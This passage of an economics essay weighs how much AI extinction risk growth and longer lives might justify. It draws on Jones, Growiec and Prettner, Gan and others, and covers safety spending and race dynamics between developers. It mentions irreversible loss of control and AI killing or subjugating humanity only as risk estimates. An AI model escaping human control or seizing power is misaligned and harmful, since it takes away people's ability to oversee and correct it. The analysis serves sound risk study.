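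An imaginary planner who counts everyone's well-being equally has to choose *T*. Let *u*(*c*) be the well-being that a person gets from a year of life while consuming *c*, with death counting as zero. The planner wants to make this as large as possible:

e^(−*δT*) · *u*(*c*)

One more year of AI costs *δ* · *u*(*c*), because there is a probability *δ* of losing everything. It brings a benefit of *g* · *c* · *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the well-being that one more dollar would add. The planner should stop when the cost has risen to equal the benefit, which happens when

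*u*(*c*) / (*c* · *u*′(*c*)) = *g* / *δ*

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Economists commonly value the life of a 40-year-old American at about $10 million. Spread over 40 remaining years, that is $250,000 a year, about six times the $40,000 an average American consumes.

If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the right side is 10. At the start, a year of life is worth only 6 years' worth of consumption, so the planner switches the AI on. This value rises as people get richer, and the planner switches the AI off when the value reaches 10. If the yearly risk is 2%, the right side is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on.

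How long the planner runs the AI at a 1% annual risk of extinction depends on how much good the extra wealth does. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, whether it takes someone from $20,000 to $40,000 or from $2 million to $4 million. The value of a year of life is then 6 + ln(*c*), where *c* is a multiple of today's consumption. The planner stops the AI when this value reaches 10, which happens when ln(*c*) is 4 and people are about 55 times as rich as they are now. At 10% growth this takes 40 years. The chance that humanity survives that long is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so the planner accepts about a one-in-three chance of extinction.

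The gains only narrowly justify this gamble. On the same scale of well-being, a year of life is worth 6 today and would be worth 10 to the survivors. With a 67% chance of survival, the expected value is 6.7, so the planner has risked everyone's life for an expected improvement of about 12%. The result is also very sensitive to the level of risk, since a 1% risk justifies 40 years of AI and a 2% risk justifies none. Jones made up both figures for illustration, and nobody can measure the real risk precisely enough to tell them apart.

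### Why wealth justifies so little risk

Economists use a number called risk aversion to measure how quickly the benefits of wealth diminish. Logarithmic utility has a risk aversion of 1, but many estimates from people's behaviour are higher. If it is 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much well-being as the one before. The first doubling might pay for a warm house and a good dentist, while a later one pays for what Jones calls a fourth flat-screen television. On Jones's scale, the first doubling raises the value of a year from 6 to 6.5, the second raises it to 6.75, and no number of doublings can raise it past 7.

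A person in this position soon has much more to lose than to gain. When consumption has risen by only 57%, a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, so the planner stops after 4.5 years. The total extinction risk is about 4%, compared with 33% under logarithmic utility. With a risk aversion of 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years and accepts a risk of about 2%.

The same reasoning gives different answers for rich and poor people. With a risk aversion of 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the American average, and 13 years to someone who consumes twice the average. The poorer person should want to run the AI even at a 2% yearly risk, while the richer one should refuse even at 1%. But the poorer person no longer has a reason to accept the risk if the owners of the machines keep the gains.

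The people who run AI companies are very rich, so on this reasoning they should be among the most cautious. But *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) suggests that the leaders likely to make the decision have an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk, judging by their public appearances and careers.

### Why longer life changes the answer

Jones's second model is more realistic. People can introduce AI once, with a single risk of extinction, or never introduce it. Without it, consumption still grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The planner also counts each future year for about 1% less than the year before. With a risk aversion of 2, total welfare is proportional to

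7/*d* − 1/(*d* + *g*)

where *g* is the growth rate and *d* is the discount rate plus the death rate, or 2% to begin with. The first term is what welfare would be if everyone already had unlimited wealth. The second is the loss from not having it yet.

Without AI, welfare is 350 − 25 = 325. With AI, 10% growth raises it to 342, and infinite consumption raises it to 350. The risk cutoff is the risk at which welfare with AI, multiplied by the chance of survival, falls to 325. This cutoff is 4.9% for 10% growth and 7.1% for infinite consumption. Even infinite consumption justifies little risk, because people would live well without AI and ordinary growth would make them richer anyway.

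If AI also halves the death rate, the average lifespan doubles from 100 years to 200. Then *d* falls to 1.5%, and the first term rises from 350 to 467. With 10% growth, total welfare is 458 and the cutoff rises to 29%.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
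| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

Wealth improves the years people would have lived anyway, but there is a limit to how good those years can get. Longer life adds new years, and the hundredth extra year can be worth about as much as the first. Jones says that deaths from disease and from AI are in the same units, so people can trade one directly against the other. A cure for cancer can justify a risk of dying in an AI catastrophe that more consumer goods can't.

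The risk worth taking therefore depends heavily on which benefits robots would bring. Factories full of robots might make everyone rich, but on this model they would justify a risk of only a few per cent unless they also helped people live longer. Jones doesn't include leisure, but it would probably work more like wealth than longer life, because free time can improve a day only so much.

Bostrom's 97% cutoff also comes from longer life. If people live 1,400 years, as he assumes, Jones's model gives a cutoff of about 50% with 10% growth and a risk aversion of 2. This cutoff is lower mainly because Jones discounts the future.

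Comparing powerful AI with no AI at all may also overstate how much risk is acceptable. Suppose the limited machines that Aguirre recommends could cut the death rate by a quarter without any risk of extinction. The cutoff for a more powerful AI that halved the rate would then be about 18% instead of 29%, because people would give up less by refusing it.

### Disagreement about the value of life

Growiec and Prettner reach far lower cutoffs. In their main case, AI raises growth to 30% a year, the discount rate is 3% and risk aversion is 1.5. They conclude that people should develop the AI only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. With a risk aversion of 2, the cutoff is about 0.001%. If extinction were certain, the gains would justify developing the AI only if extinction came at least 196 years after the AI took over.

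They assume faster growth than Jones does, so pessimism about the benefits can't explain the difference. Most of it comes from the value they place on a year of life. With a risk aversion of 1.5, the figures in their tables imply that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's six. For a person who consumes $40,000 a year, that would be about $17 million for each year of life. People who accept dangerous jobs for somewhat higher pay don't act as if their lives were worth nearly that much. Using Jones's value of six in the same calculation raises the cutoff from 0.28% to about 16%.

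Growiec and Prettner also give less weight to medicine. They accept that AI could lower other risks of extinction, but consider those risks tiny compared with the danger from AI itself. That may be true, but Jones's high cutoffs come from preventing ordinary deaths, not asteroid strikes or nuclear winters.

Jones's own cutoffs for wealth may also be too low, because they assume a fixed ceiling on well-being. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, repeats the economist Philip Trammell's objection that new inventions can raise that ceiling. Someone with infinite wealth a thousand years ago could not have bought an antibiotic or a phone call to a distant child. If AI raised the ceiling from 7 to 8 on Jones's scale, the cutoff for infinite consumption would rise from 7.1% to 19%.

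The same post corrects the first model in the opposite direction. In that model, Jones assumes that growth stops when the AI stops, which makes stopping look worse than it is. If the economy keeps growing at 2% without AI, and the danger arrives gradually, the best length of time to run the AI under almost logarithmic utility falls from 37 years to 15. With a risk aversion of 2, the planner no longer runs the AI.

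### Is extinction just a large number of deaths?

Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, because each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. He acknowledges that many people feel the two are different, and that accounting for this could lower the cutoffs.

Suppose the choice is between a disaster that will certainly kill 830 million people and a one-in-ten chance that all 8.3 billion die. The expected number of deaths is the same. Someone might reasonably prefer the gamble, since it offers a 90% chance that nobody dies. But if it goes wrong, nobody is left to have children, rebuild cities or finish what the dead cared about, whereas the survivors of the first disaster could still do all of this.

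*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that people can partly hedge against their own deaths by having children, but can't hedge against extinction. Treating individual death and extinction as equal risks ignores this difference. For example, a mother might accept a dangerous operation to have more years with her family, but refuse the same odds if her children would die with her.

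We can estimate how much it matters by adding a value for humanity's survival to Jones's model. With 10% growth and half the death rate, the cutoff is 29% without this value. It falls to 17% if people value survival in itself as much as all the welfare in the future without AI, and to 3.6% if they value it ten times as much. These estimates assume that humanity's survival is equally valuable with or without AI. Someone who expects AI to improve every later generation's life would dispute that.

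Jones also ran the calculations with a lower discount rate, which gives much more weight to the future. If AI brings infinite consumption but no medical progress, the cutoff then falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. This fits Bostrom's earlier argument that caution protects an enormous future. But if AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff rises to 91%, because longer lives would benefit all the generations to come.

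The 91% figure depends partly on a questionable assumption about population. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, and the model counts the extra people as a benefit. To show that the assumption isn't essential, he gives another example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, in which doubling lifespans still justifies a risk as high as 50%. If the aim were more people, more births could achieve it without risking extinction.

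harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, shows how sensitive the results are to the value of a larger population. In these calculations AI brings infinite consumption and doubles population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The cutoff is 52% if every additional person counts fully, 36% if the value of extra people diminishes logarithmically, and 8% if it diminishes faster. None of these choices is obviously correct, and the disagreement about them is moral rather than economic.

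### How the cutoffs compare with the surveyed risks

An AI that could raise growth to 10% a year would be much more powerful than today's systems, so the relevant risk is the risk under rapid AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give a 10% chance that AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is rapid. AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave a median estimate of 10% for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

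With a risk aversion of 2, a 10% risk of extinction is too high if AI brings only wealth, but acceptable if it also doubles lifespans. Two people who agree about the danger could therefore disagree about going ahead because only one of them expects medical breakthroughs. The superforecasters' overall estimate of 2.4% is below all four cutoffs in the table for a risk aversion of 2, while Karnofsky's 50% is above them all. LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01% is below even Growiec and Prettner's main cutoff of 0.28%.

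These comparisons are rough because the forecasters' 10% includes disasters that most people survive and the researchers' 10% includes subjugation. In Jones's model, everyone either dies or lives in a richer world, so subjugation is left out. If subjugation made the rest of everyone's life worth half as much as it is today, a 10% chance of it would be about as bad as a 5% chance of extinction.

### Paying to reduce the risk

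A cutoff only covers whether to take the risk, but people may also be able to reduce it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that somebody will develop the AI anyway and asks how much reducing the risk would be worth. He starts with Covid-19, which posed a roughly 0.3% risk of death. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output while trying to avoid that risk, although he doesn't claim this was the right amount.

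An estimate based on the value of life is even larger. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the $85,000 the American economy produces per person each year. That is the value of removing the entire risk, so Jones adjusts it for how effectively spending reduces the risk.

In his main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years, and safety spending can remove at most half of that risk. He assumes that spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output on safety every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. That share is more than six times what Furman says now goes into data centres and their equipment. The main case assumes that people give no weight to future generations. If they also cared about one later generation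 as large as the present one, the best share would be 29.5%.

Nobody knows how well the spending would work, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best share of output to spend averaged 8.1%, but in a third of the simulations it was zero. This happens when the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it. For example, if the risk in the main case were 0.1% instead of 1%, the planner would spend nothing. Jones considers spending $100 billion a year on safety in the United States easy to justify, though the results don't support unlimited spending.

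Growiec and Prettner calculate that, with logarithmic utility, people should be willing to permanently give up 87.5% of their consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Consumption in their scenario grows by 30% a year, so even after giving up that much, people would be back at today's standard of living in about seven years. It would still be very hard to persuade people to accept such a policy, especially those who already struggle to pay for food.

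Money also has to buy useful research. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that only about 400 people worldwide worked on AI alignment in 2022, though there are surely more now. If spending on this research suddenly rose to several per cent of world output, it would pay for many people who didn't yet know how to help.

### Using the time well

Safety research can also reduce the risk by taking up computing power that would otherwise be used to make AI more capable. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among serving customers, safety research and developing stronger systems. The paper's example uses the AI Futures Project's judgments, including a 75% chance of irreversible loss of control if development proceeds at full speed.

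In Gan's alternative, the company spends the first months entirely on safety research and then develops its systems at the original pace. Because computing power doubles every six months in the example, a company that starts a year late can follow the same path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use more of the rest for safety. This policy can reduce the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, while reducing the value of the company's services over five years by 13%.

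Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, so the 8% is only illustrative. The catastrophe in the example is loss of control, which people might survive. But if it meant extinction, a 75% risk would exceed all of Jones's main cutoffs with a risk aversion of 2, while an 8% risk would be acceptable if AI doubled lifespans. Changing how developers use their time could therefore matter more than finding a precise cutoff.

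The danger could also arrive before most of the benefits, although Jones's first two models have them arrive at the same time. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) compares the economy to a chain. Machines would have to take over nearly all the weak links, including decisions that still need people, to make the economy much more productive, but breaking a single link can do great damage. An AI that was superb at software and poor at everything else might add little to growth and still help someone attack the financial system. People would then face the risk for years without the wealth or cures meant to justify it.

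The planner in these models also has no competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If there are more than a certain number of companies, they race to build AGI even though building it has a negative expected value for them. A company that stopped would still face the danger from its rivals' machines, so it might as well try to win. In some cases, mergers, limits on resources or binding commitments can improve the outcome.
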